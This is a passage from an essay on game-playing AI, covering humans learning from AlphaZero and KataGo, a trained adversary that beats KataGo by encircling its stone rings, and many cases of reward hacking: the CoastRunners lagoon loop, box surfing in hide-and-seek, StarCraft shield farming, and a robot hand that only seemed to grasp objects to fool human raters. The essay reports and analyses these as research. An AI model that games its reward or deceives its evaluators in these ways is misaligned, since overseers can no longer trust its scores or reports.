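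In the last test, four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared one.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
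| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster developed White's bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The bishop reaches the same square, but the pawn move has weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can now give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better, but the same sacrifice loses if Black's pawn has not moved.

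Chess players have long known how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but the combination surprised the grandmaster, who went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four. Holland would have expected new ideas to combine familiar ones in this way.

Teaching sometimes failed. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a concept that involves playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle on this concept before being taught it, but after the teaching rejected the right move in another because the opponent could try to keep the extra material. Some grandmasters also mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

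Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is a proof of concept. It had no comparison group that studied other difficult puzzles, so the grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers think top players are less prone to this because they already look for such moves. They also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which is probably the best move but has not been proved to be.

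The concepts still have no names. Schut and colleagues describe one roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that their descriptions may miss much of what a concept involves. A chess teacher can explain a fork in a sentence, but these grandmasters seem to have learned something useful that neither they nor the researchers can yet put into words.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

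*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. The program KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the human move and after the move it would have played. The closer the two estimates were, the higher the human move scored for quality.

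Quality changed little for 66 years. It rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared in 2017.

To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the point in each game where the sequence of moves first differed from every earlier game in their records. This point should come later each year as the records grow, and for decades it did, but after 2016 it began to come earlier.

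The two changes are connected. Before the superhuman programs, a novel move scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than a familiar one, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Familiar moves then improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11. Novel moves were still worse on average, but by only 0.09 points, so players no longer gave up much by trying them.

Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had merely memorised the programs' moves. They removed the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest still showed the improvement. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99 per cent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not help.

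These tests are good evidence that professionals learned something general, but they can't show whether the players could explain it. The choice of judge also matters a little, because players who train with programs like KataGo will come to agree with KataGo even where it is wrong. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people and such a program choose the same move.

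*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that suggests the new programs, rather than something else, improved Go play around 2017. Players serving in the Korean army had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

According to the same review, after a free deep-learning program came out in early 2017, the quality of players' moves rose by more than half a percentage point within a year. The gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

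People may still have had more to learn from the programs after the levelling off. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185 and reports that no human player has passed 3,900. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Some of that gap comes from calculation, which people could not copy even if they understood every idea behind it.

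### Explanations in words

People can now ask a language model why a chess program prefers a move. Press and Golubev (2026) tested how good the answers are in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They reasoned that a real explanation should also apply to positions the model has not seen. If a move is good because it puts pressure on the enemy king, the positions that follow should usually have that pressure, and positions after a weaker move should have less of it.

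The model is given four positions that can follow the best move and four that can follow a weaker one. It then writes a short rule in code that should be true only of the first group. The test uses 24 new positions. Eight follow the best move, eight follow the weaker move, and eight are near misses, in which the player starts with the best move but later throws the advantage away. The rule's score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups.

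When asked directly, eight leading models averaged between 3 and 17 per cent. Many of their rules described incidental features of the board. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 proposed that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, which was true of all the examples but also of every near miss.

Press and Golubev then had the models search for better rules. A model proposes 100 rules one at a time, and a program checks each on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. The rule "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones, so it is worth keeping. The program discards rules that barely separate the two groups, and it usually discards rules that largely repeat an earlier one. To explain a particular move, it picks the remaining rules that best fit the positions on either side of the choice.

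This raised the averages to between 17 and 30 per cent, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 3 to 30. The method also improved all eight models' scores for Go.

Each score is the lowest of three results on eight positions each, so tossing a coin would average about 35 per cent. A sensible rule can score lower than that if it separates good moves from bad ones but is also true of the near misses. The low scores therefore show that the rules fail on particular kinds of position, not that they are worse than guessing.

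Chess masters showed no clear preference for the guided explanations either. Fifteen titled players made 232 comparisons and preferred the guided explanation 60 per cent of the time, but the margin of error includes 50 per cent. When two masters judged the same pair, they agreed only 63 per cent of the time.

Even a perfect score would solve only part of Wiener's problem. The rules describe positions that a program rates highly, but Press and Golubev do not try to reproduce the program's calculation. Many of the rules use ideas that players have had for centuries, such as being ahead in material or keeping both bishops.

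### Chess from a shuffled start

People can also misunderstand a program by assuming its skill is more general than it is. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that another team built to play chess without search. The network is rated 2750 in ordinary chess, which is grandmaster level, but it plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start.

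The rules for moving the pieces and the principles of good play are almost unchanged. A human grandmaster would lose the benefit of memorised openings but still play very well. Anyone who had seen only the network's ordinary games could easily have assumed it had the same general understanding.

Lomasov and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the network by fitting probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre, on ordinary positions and testing them on 240 positions from Chess960. The probes' accuracy fell by 1 to 12 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. Their abstract gives the drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but only four of their 18 comparisons show a fall of 10 points or more. Fitting the probes to ordinary positions may also explain some of the fall.

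They also found that the six concepts became harder to detect in the network's later layers, and they call the representations there "alien". A more ordinary explanation comes from McGrath and colleagues, who saw information about threats fade in AlphaZero's later layers too. They suggested that AlphaZero had already used the information or had stored it in a form that a simple probe cannot read. The network's poor play from shuffled positions is much better evidence of a narrow skill than the probe results are.

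### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Although KataGo is strong enough to grade professionals' moves, it has a weakness that went unnoticed for several years. An opponent can exploit it by getting KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo does not treat the ring as in danger until it is too late to save.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers found this by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker won all 1,048 games against a version that did not search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, the attacker still won 973 of 1,000 games. Amateurs can use the same trick, as Lantz described.

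KataGo's developer tried to repair the program by training it on examples of the attack. This seemed to work at first. Against a version released in May 2023, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo did not search, and none of 400 when KataGo examined 600 positions a move. The researchers then trained their attacker further, and it won again. In one game it beat KataGo when KataGo was examining 100,000 positions a move, with the ring at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

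The developer added more examples in February 2024, but the repairs made the attack harder without removing its cause. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker, which builds a larger and longer ring, still won 56 per cent of its games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move.

A person can see that a surrounded ring is in danger anywhere on the board, because the same rule of capture applies everywhere. KataGo seems to have learned in training to recognise particular rings instead. The people who maintain the program could describe the weakness accurately and produce examples of it at will, but that was not enough to fix it. Samuel had claimed that control grows with understanding, but in this case control grew much more slowly than understanding.

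### How long it took

People have come to understand the programs' discoveries at very different speeds. The writers Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's chess games and noticed that it often pushed a rook's pawn up the board to hem in the enemy king. The concepts that Schut and colleagues taught took longer and required access to the network.

| What there was to understand | When the program appeared | What people achieved |
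|---|---|---|
| A backgammon opening | early 1990s | most serious players had adopted it by 1995 |
| Better moves in Go | 2016–17 | professionals' gains levelled off in under two years |
| AlphaZero's use of the rook's pawn | 2017 | a book described it in 2019 |
| AlphaZero's late concepts | 2017 | four grandmasters had partly learned some by 2023 |
| KataGo's weakness with rings | 2019 | researchers found it in 2022 and could still exploit it in 2024 |

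Wiener was right that understanding lags behind performance. Two years is a long time compared with 40 days of training, and nobody has yet described some of the programs' ideas. But in these cases the delay depended more on what people could try for themselves than on the machine's speed, which Wiener thought mattered most. Players quickly took up openings they could test in their own games, while a weakness that appears only in positions nobody normally reaches stayed hidden until somebody built a program to look for it.

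The delay also did no harm, because a Go program waits for its opponent and losing a game has minor consequences. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as still a rare case where machines' strategies have changed how people solve problems, so we have little evidence about how long people take to learn from machines in other fields.

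Repeating the grandmaster experiment with each new generation of chess programs would show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The new experiments would need more players, and a comparison group that studied ordinary hard puzzles for the same number of hours. The lag would be shrinking if players needed less study to learn the newest program's concepts, or if researchers could explain those concepts in words that helped a player who had seen no examples. It would be growing if each generation's concepts took longer to teach, or if fewer of them could be taught at all.

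The case of KataGo suggests a harder test, in which researchers examine a new program's network and predict which kinds of position it will misjudge before anyone has trained an attacker against it.

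## When the winning strategy is not what the designers wanted

The program that beat KataGo by surrounding its ring of stones obeyed every rule of Go. Many people would still call its trick a loophole, though they call AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol brilliant. Both were legal and surprised experts, so neither legality nor surprise explains the difference. People found loopholes in games long before programs did, and one of the clearest examples comes from a football match.

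### An own goal that made sense

On 27 January 1994, Barbados played Grenada for a place in the finals of the Caribbean Cup. Only the winner of their three-team group would go through. Grenada and Puerto Rico had three points each and Barbados had none, so a Barbados win would leave all three level on points, and goal difference would decide the group.

The organisers had added an unusual rule to make sure every match had a winner. If the score was level after 90 minutes, the first goal in extra time ended the match, and RSSSF's *Shell Caribbean Cup 1994* records that it counted as two goals in the table. The rule had already helped Grenada, whose 1–0 win over Puerto Rico two days earlier was recorded as 2–0. Grenada therefore started the match against Barbados with a goal difference of +2, while Barbados had −1.

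| Result | Barbados's goal difference | Grenada's goal difference | Who goes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados win 2–1 | 0 | +1 | Grenada |
| Barbados win 3–1 | +1 | 0 | Barbados |
| Barbados win 3–2 in normal time | 0 | +1 | Grenada |
| 2–2, then Barbados score in extra time (counted as 4–2) | +1 | 0 | Barbados |
| Grenada win 3–2 in normal time | −2 | +3 | Grenada |

Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. Barbados tried for a third goal and couldn't get it. In the 87th minute, one of its defenders deliberately put the ball into his own net to make the score 2–2.

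Some invented probabilities show why the own goal was sensible. Suppose Barbados had a 5 per cent chance of scoring again in the last three minutes. Suppose also that, after the own goal, it had an 80 per cent chance of keeping the score level until extra time and a 50 per cent chance of winning from there. The own goal then raised its chance of going through from 5 per cent to 40 per cent.

Grenada then needed a goal at either end, since it would qualify by winning or losing 3–2. Its players attacked both goals and Barbados defended both. According to a 2005 book on sports law, quoted by Snopes, the defender who had scored the own goal went and stood beside Grenada's goalkeeper. Barbados held out and scored four minutes into extra time. Grenada's coach complained that a team is "supposed to score against the opponents to win, not for them".

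FIFA, football's governing body, took no action because Barbados had broken no rule. *When Sports Rules Go Awry* (Kendall and Lenten, 2016) describes how four women's badminton pairs at the 2012 Olympics tried to lose group matches to get easier opponents in the next rounds. Officials disqualified all eight players for, among other things, "not using one's best efforts to win a match". Unlike Barbados, the pairs had broken a rule, because badminton's written rules required players to try to win.

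Kendall and Lenten trace such cases to a difference in aims. Administrators want to entertain spectators, make money and develop the sport, while athletes mostly want to win. The rules are supposed to make trying to win serve the administrators' aims, but for about seven minutes in 1994 they did not.

### Eurisko's fleets

A program exploited a game's rules in much the same way in 1981. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered a national tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction game he had never played. Players designed a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget and then fought with it. Lenat gave the rules to Eurisko, his self-modifying program, and had it test designs in simulated battles.

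Most players brought about 20 ships. Lenat brought 96, most of them slow and carrying many small weapons, and won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to reward a more agile fleet. According to Lenat, Eurisko found that a fleet could stay agile by destroying its own damaged ships, and he won again. The organisers then told him they would stop holding the tournament if he won a third time, and he retired.

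Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent, and said that neither could have won without the other, though the story is often told as a victory by the machine alone. He weeded out the program's bad rules of thumb after each long run. The split is his own estimate, and nearly everything known about how the fleets came about also comes from him. The tournament wins are good evidence that the fleets worked, but much weaker evidence that a program could have found them by itself.

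### Why a good measure stops being good

The Traveller organisers wanted an enjoyable contest but could not score enjoyment, so they scored battles. A measurable score used in place of the designers' goal is called a proxy. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, becomes possible when a strategy can score well without achieving that goal.

Dharna and colleagues give two reasons why designers have little choice about using proxies. Success may come so rarely that a program rewarded only for success would have nothing to learn from, or nobody may be able to define success exactly. They connect the problems proxies cause with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

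Suppose a boat-racing video game awards 10 points for each of 30 targets along the course and 200 for finishing. A boat that hits every target and finishes the race scores 500 points in two minutes. As long as players are just racing, a high score is a good sign that they raced well.

Suppose a lagoon beside the course has three targets that reappear a few seconds after a boat hits them. A boat can circle the lagoon in six seconds and collect 30 points per lap, so in two minutes it completes 20 laps and scores 600. A program trained to increase its score can find this loop without planning it. The boat enters the lagoon by chance and scores well there, so training makes the same turns more likely, and later training improves the timing.

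The designer could raise the bonus for finishing, but the size needed depends on the time limit. With two minutes, any bonus above 300 makes finishing the better choice. With ten minutes, circling earns 3,000 points, so the bonus has to exceed 2,700. With no limit, no bonus is large enough. Stopping the targets from reappearing would work for any time limit, because the lagoon would then be worth 30 points in total.

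In 2016, researchers at OpenAI tested a learning program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They had included it in a set of racing games for testing such programs, assuming that the score would reflect how well a boat raced. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

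This play was superhuman as measured by the game's points. Dharna and colleagues observe that nobody could have found the problem by reading the scoring rules alone, because a slightly different arrangement of the targets might have made the race worth finishing.

### Hide-and-seek

The fullest record of a program switching between clever play and exploiting loopholes comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe the game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Players could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

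Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, nobody scored and the seekers could not move, so the hiders had time to prepare. After that, the hiders received +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Any player who strayed too far outside the arena lost 10 points. Players neither gained nor lost points for using boxes or ramps.

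The players learned by self-play, so each new strategy on one side gave the other side a new problem. The last figure in this table comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | both | hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | hiders | build shelters from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes |
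| About 100 million | seekers | push a ramp against a shelter and jump in |
| About 110 million | hiders | drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them before building |
| About 380 million | seekers | climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| About 458 million | hiders | lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues expected the fourth strategy, locking the ramps, to be the last, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. After about 270 million more games, the seekers began riding boxes, which the researchers called box surfing.

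Box surfing works because a player in the simulation moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground. If it is also gripping the box it stands on, the box moves with it. A real person standing on a box can't slide it along by pushing with their feet, because the push on the body and the push on the box cancel out. The hiders never fully stopped box surfing, because teams of one or two often ran out of time before they could lock every box.

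Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the arena, where no seeker could use it. According to an OpenAI list reproduced by Packt Hub, seekers responded by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, which launched them into the air.

In an early version the arena had no edge, and hiders learned to pick up a wall or box and run away behind it forever. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way, but OpenAI lists the escape as something that happened in rare cases. The researchers stopped it with walls around the arena and a penalty for leaving.

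In a variant of the game, the hiders found an unexpected strategy that didn't depend on strange physics. Seekers earned points by collecting 50 pieces of food from the middle of the arena, and hiders lost the same number of points. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers were still frozen, two hiders pushed them into a corner and a third brought boxes to wall them in. Baker and colleagues call this "completely surprising", though children might well have thought of the same strategy.

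Recent work suggests which of these strategies depend on knowing the simulation. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes a one-against-one version for pretrained models, which already know about walls and ramps from their training data and keep written notes between games. With five games to a round, they were building shelters by the fourth round and crossing walls with ramps by the tenth. *AgentGarten* cautions against comparing learning speeds directly, since the 2019 players started with no knowledge. General knowledge is enough to suggest a shelter or a ramp, but not to suggest that players could ride a box by pushing on themselves.

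### Flaws in the score and flaws in the environment

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the score is wrong, and a program can score well while playing within the game as intended. CoastRunners is an example, because hitting targets is a normal part of the game. In the second, the score is reasonable, but the environment allows something it shouldn't. Box surfing is an example, because seekers are supposed to see hiders and the fault lies in the physics.

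Researchers built a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate learning program controlling each soldier on one side. They rewarded the programs for damaging the enemy. Soldiers of one race, the Protoss, have shields that recover over time, and the programs learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and a 50-point shield. Killing it at once earns 150 points, but each time the programs let the shield recover, they can earn another 50.

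The other case came from experiments without the extra reward for damage. The programs' soldiers ran out of the area the programs controlled, and the game handed them to its built-in AI, which was fairly good at fighting and won battles for the programs. Scores rose, and the researchers thought the programs were learning to fight until they looked at the battles. The score rightly rewarded winning, but it didn't take into account whether the programs or the built-in AI did the fighting.

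The two kinds can be hard to separate, because the division is a practical one about what to repair. The researchers fixed the second StarCraft case by changing what happened at the boundary, but Dharna and colleagues point out that they could have penalised the programs for leaving instead, and would then have called it a flaw in the score. For endless running, OpenAI changed both.

MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that’s by cheating* (2018) describes a program that learned eight old video games by making small changes to how it played and keeping those that helped. In Q*bert, an arcade game from 1982, it found a software bug that gave it points. It also found a way to progress through the game by carefully timed suicide. The bug was a flaw in the environment, but the suicides used the game's ordinary rules, and a human player might be proud of working out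 the same trick.

A simulation can also be wrong because another program learned it. In 2018, researchers trained a network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player inside the imitation. The player found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs, and could even put out a fireball that was starting to form. None of this worked in the real game. Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers' explanation that the player was reaching situations unlike those the network had learned from, where the network's predictions were wrong. People who regard games as a special case worry about this danger of imperfect simulators.

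### Whether testing would remove them

A sceptic could say that these are all ordinary bugs, of the kind that testing finds and programmers fix in all software, and that none of them is special to learning programs.

Several cases support the sceptic. In 2024 a programmer trained a program to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had reached before, so that it would explore. It left the first house, then stayed near animated water and flowers, which kept producing slightly new screens. The programmer raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the program went on to explore the rest of the map. Baker and colleagues also thought their arena was too limited to produce more than the six strategies, so further surprises were unlikely there too.

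But a learning program is more likely than an ordinary user to find a rare bug, and it can learn to repeat it. Suppose a glitch happens by chance once in ten million games. Testers who play a thousand games have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it, and if they miss it, most users will never see it either. A program that plays 380 million games will run into it about 38 times by chance alone. If the glitch earns reward, training makes the program more likely to trigger it after each encounter, until it does so in nearly every game.

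Exploits can appear late in training, which makes testing harder. A tester who inspected the hide-and-seek players after 200 million games would have found a stable contest with no box surfing, and could reasonably have concluded that the arena worked as intended. A better learner may also find exploits that weaker ones missed, as happened in the dungeon game NetHack.

Fixing one loophole can also open another. OpenAI walled in its arena to stop the endless running, and the hiders then used the corners to get rid of ramps. In Australian football, a defender can put the ball over his own team's scoring line, which gives the opponents one point but his own side the ball. In 2006 the league let players restart more quickly after such a score, which Kendall and Lenten believe made conceding the point more attractive. One team did this 11 times while winning the 2008 final, and the league restricted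 the tactic in 2009. The league's rules committee made 51 changes in its first two decades, compared with 17 in the 20 years before, though many had other purposes.

The StarCraft cases are weaker evidence for this pattern than they look. Dharna and colleagues introduce them as a repair followed by a new exploit. But Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, told them that the soldiers ran away in "the first experiments" without the damage reward. It is unclear from his account which exploit came first, and repairing one may not have led to the other.

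Nobody knows how often programs find such exploits. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published an earlier collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, about programs that improve by copying, random variation and selection. They chose 32 of 90 submissions as a "greatest hits", so their collection, like the 2026 one by Dharna and colleagues, can't show how common exploits are. Published papers, on the other hand, underreport exploits, because researchers usually treat them as a nuisance, fix them and leave them out.

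Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight. Once somebody has explained the lagoon or the shields, people overestimate how easily they would have spotted the mistake beforehand. That makes testing look more reliable than it is. The sceptic is probably right about any single bug in a small game, given enough time, but has much less reason to be confident that testing has found every bug.

### Who can tell a strategy from an exploit

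Nothing in these programs distinguishes strategies the designers wanted from strategies they didn't. Training made both shelter-building and box surfing more likely, by the same formula, because both earned reward. The CoastRunners program was trained to increase its score and had no information that the designers cared about the race, so it could not have been disobeying them.

Researchers can compare the score with a second measure. In CoastRunners they could count how often the boat finishes the race, and for box surfing they could test whether the trick still works in a more accurate simulator. These checks don't depend on anyone's opinion once the measure is fixed, but choosing the measure means deciding what counts as success. Somebody who wanted the highest possible CoastRunners score would see no reason to count finishes.

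A program can also learn an unintended strategy when people decide the reward. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people compare short videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding it. The people knew what they wanted but rewarded this behavior because they were judging the grasp from the video, which was only a proxy for it. The researchers then added visual cues to help them judge depth.

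Designers do not always know what they want in advance. Baker and colleagues present box surfing as one of six stages in the growth of sophisticated tool use, but near the end of the same paper they list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should prevent. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected it to happen, "but it was exciting when it did." Both reactions are reasonable, since box surfing is ingenious as play in an invented world but useless as practice for a robot that will have to move real boxes.

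Opinion of an unintended tactic can also change, even when the tactic stays the same. A baseball pitcher may deliberately throw four balls too wide to hit, which lets a dangerous batter walk to first base but prevents a hit that could take him further. Kendall and Lenten assume that the people who wrote the rules did not intend this, but it is now an accepted tactic.

Whether a winning method counts as a strategy or an exploit depends on what the designers intended, or sometimes on what whoever runs the game later intends. The question hardly comes up for AlphaGo's 37th move because people care about winning under the rules in Go, and the score measures exactly that. Any legal move that helps to win is therefore good play. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the points stood in for racing, and in hide-and-seek the simulated physics stood in for the real world.

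The trick against KataGo gave the researchers who trained the attacker what they wanted, a way to beat the program. But it also showed KataGo's developer a fault, because the program's wins over ordinary opponents had been taken as evidence that it understood the game in general.

In all these cases people could see the result before deciding whether they approved. With Wiener's war-game machine, which might win on points while losing the country, people could not wait for the result, so its designers would have to recognise the exploit before the machine used it.

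## What can be predicted before a system is trained

Designers who want to catch an exploit before a machine uses it need to predict it. In chess, anyone who knows that one player is much stronger expects that player to win, even without knowing which moves will win the game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, examined this kind of knowledge in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*.

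### Knowing the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. An amateur guessing either man's next move can only look for the best move on the board, so he would guess the same move for both in any given position. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of how the game will end. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport can't predict the driver's next turn but is confident of getting there.

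*Vinge's Principle*, a page on the AI reference site Arbital, explains why the moves are harder to predict. Someone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by copying it. So people who write a program that plays better than they do can't predict all its moves without a machine's help.

A weaker player may still predict most of a stronger player's moves. A club player can guess many of a champion's moves, such as obvious recaptures, and lose because of the few they can't guess. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for very simple games. In the game of 21 counters, anyone who knows about multiples of four can predict a perfect player's winning moves.

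A program can be hard to predict without being skilled. Arbital describes a hypothetical program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the odds that an observer gave for Deep Blue's move. The observer is equally unsure what either program will do next, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue should worry its opponent, because the program has probably found a good move, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake. If a bug really did pick Deep Blue's strange rook move against Kasparov in 1997, that move was like one of RandomBlue's.

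Predicting that a driver will reach the airport depends on knowing that the driver wants to get there and is able to. In CoastRunners, the researchers could have correctly predicted a high score, but they wrongly expected the boat to race. Arbital suggests inferring a program's goal from its past results, which helps only if those results distinguish between the possible goals. Until the boat finds the lagoon, where it can score without finishing the race, its results would be much the same whether its goal was to race well or to score well.

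Ability can also be a misleading guide to results. KataGo's record would have led almost anyone to expect it to beat an amateur, but an amateur who knew the ring trick would have won.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice who can't predict a chess program's moves still knows it won't knock over the board, because the novice knows everything the program is able to do. The designers of the hide-and-seek arena didn't know everything their agents could do, and discovered this when hiders pushed ramps through the arena's walls.

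### Forecasting strength in Hex

Yudkowsky takes a player's strength as given. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) asked whether small experiments could predict the strength of programs that need far more computation to train. Jones used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. The rules work on a board of any size, so the game is easy to make harder.

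Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. Jones then rated 2,800 saved versions by having them play one another, with perfect play set at zero. For each board, Jones took the best rating at each amount of training. The ratings start on a flat stretch at the level of random play, climb in a straight line and level off at perfect play. The climb follows

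$$R = 510\log_{10}C - 430\,b - 4400$$

Here *R* is the rating, *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and *b* is the width of the board. Ten times as much training adds 510 points, while each extra row and column subtracts 430. Perfect play therefore needs about seven times as much training for each one-unit increase in board width, since 10^(430/510) ≈ 7. On a 9-by-9 board, the formula gives these results.

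| Operations in training | Rating | Expected score against perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | −1,640 | 0.008% |
| 10¹⁴ | −1,130 | 0.15% |
| 10¹⁵ | −620 | 2.7% |
| 10¹⁶ | −110 | 35% |

When Jones fitted the formula to small boards alone, it predicted the results on larger ones well, and the error shrank rapidly with each board size added to the fit. Jones had already trained on the larger boards, so this is slightly weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance. The formula is less reliable for the weakest players. Jones writes that random play falls 500 points further behind perfect play with each board size, but the fitted numbers give 270.

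In Hex, training can replace search during play. With ten times as much training, a program needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, so one that had examined 64 positions a move could examine about four. This trade held until the program was examining only one position a move. Ashby wanted to separate good judgement from looking further ahead, but in Hex many combinations of the two give the same strength.

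Jones wondered whether strength would jump suddenly, which might mean that a program had reached a key insight, but found no jumps. The curves could still hide sudden changes in strategy, because a rating averages over many games and Jones's curves take the best of many training runs. New strategies did appear abruptly in hide-and-seek, and many chess concepts became detectable in AlphaZero during the same short stretch of training.

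### When larger networks play worse

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar straight lines in Connect Four and Pentago, two games about getting tokens in a row. They wrote the expected score of network *i* against network *j* as

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + (N_j/N_i)^{\alpha}}$$

where *N* is the size of a network. The exponent α was 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, so a network twice as large as its opponent scores about 65 per cent. The same formula works for the amount of training, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games. Twice as much training then gives a score of 59 per cent, compared with 71 per cent by Jones's formula for Hex. The lines are straight in all three games, but researchers have to measure the slope for each.

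They also have to measure the right thing. Neumann and Gros tested how accurately the Connect Four networks judged random positions labelled by a perfect solver. Larger networks won more games, but they were hardly better at identifying who was winning in these positions.

In Oware, a game of moving and capturing seeds, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Neumann and Gros first suspected that the cause was the format in which the network received the board. Two years later, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reported the same reversal in checkers and offered another explanation.

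Players of both games remove pieces until one side has none left, so many different games end in the same few, nearly empty positions. These come up in training about as often as common openings. The larger Oware networks learned the endings better and the openings worse. The largest one got better at early positions for a while, then lost some of what it had learned. The improvement in endings was worth less than the loss in openings, because a short search can solve most endings anyway. The frequency of late positions does not fully explain the problem, since leaving them out of training does not fix it.

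Anyone extrapolating from the small Oware networks would have expected the large ones to play better. Neumann and Gros noticed a clue in the rules only after the large networks had failed. They could test their explanation properly by naming another game of this kind and predicting the reversal before training any networks.

### Trying out new rules for chess

A rating does not describe a program's style of play. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) wanted to know how chess would be played under rules that few people had tried. They made nine variants, each with one main change to the rules, and trained AlphaZero from scratch on each. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, studied the games.

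The effects of even a small rule change are hard to predict by reasoning alone. Removing castling from chess, for example, leaves kings exposed, which might encourage players to attack or make them too worried about their own kings to try. AlphaZero drew fewer games without castling than in ordinary chess, and Kramnik found that both sides could often attack at once.

| Rule change | White's score at one second a move | Knight's value in pawns | Queen's value in pawns |
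|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 3.05 | 9.5 |
| No castling | 53.3% | 2.97 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 53.0% | 2.95 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can always move two squares | 56.8% | 2.25 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 52.8% | 1.80 | 5.92 |

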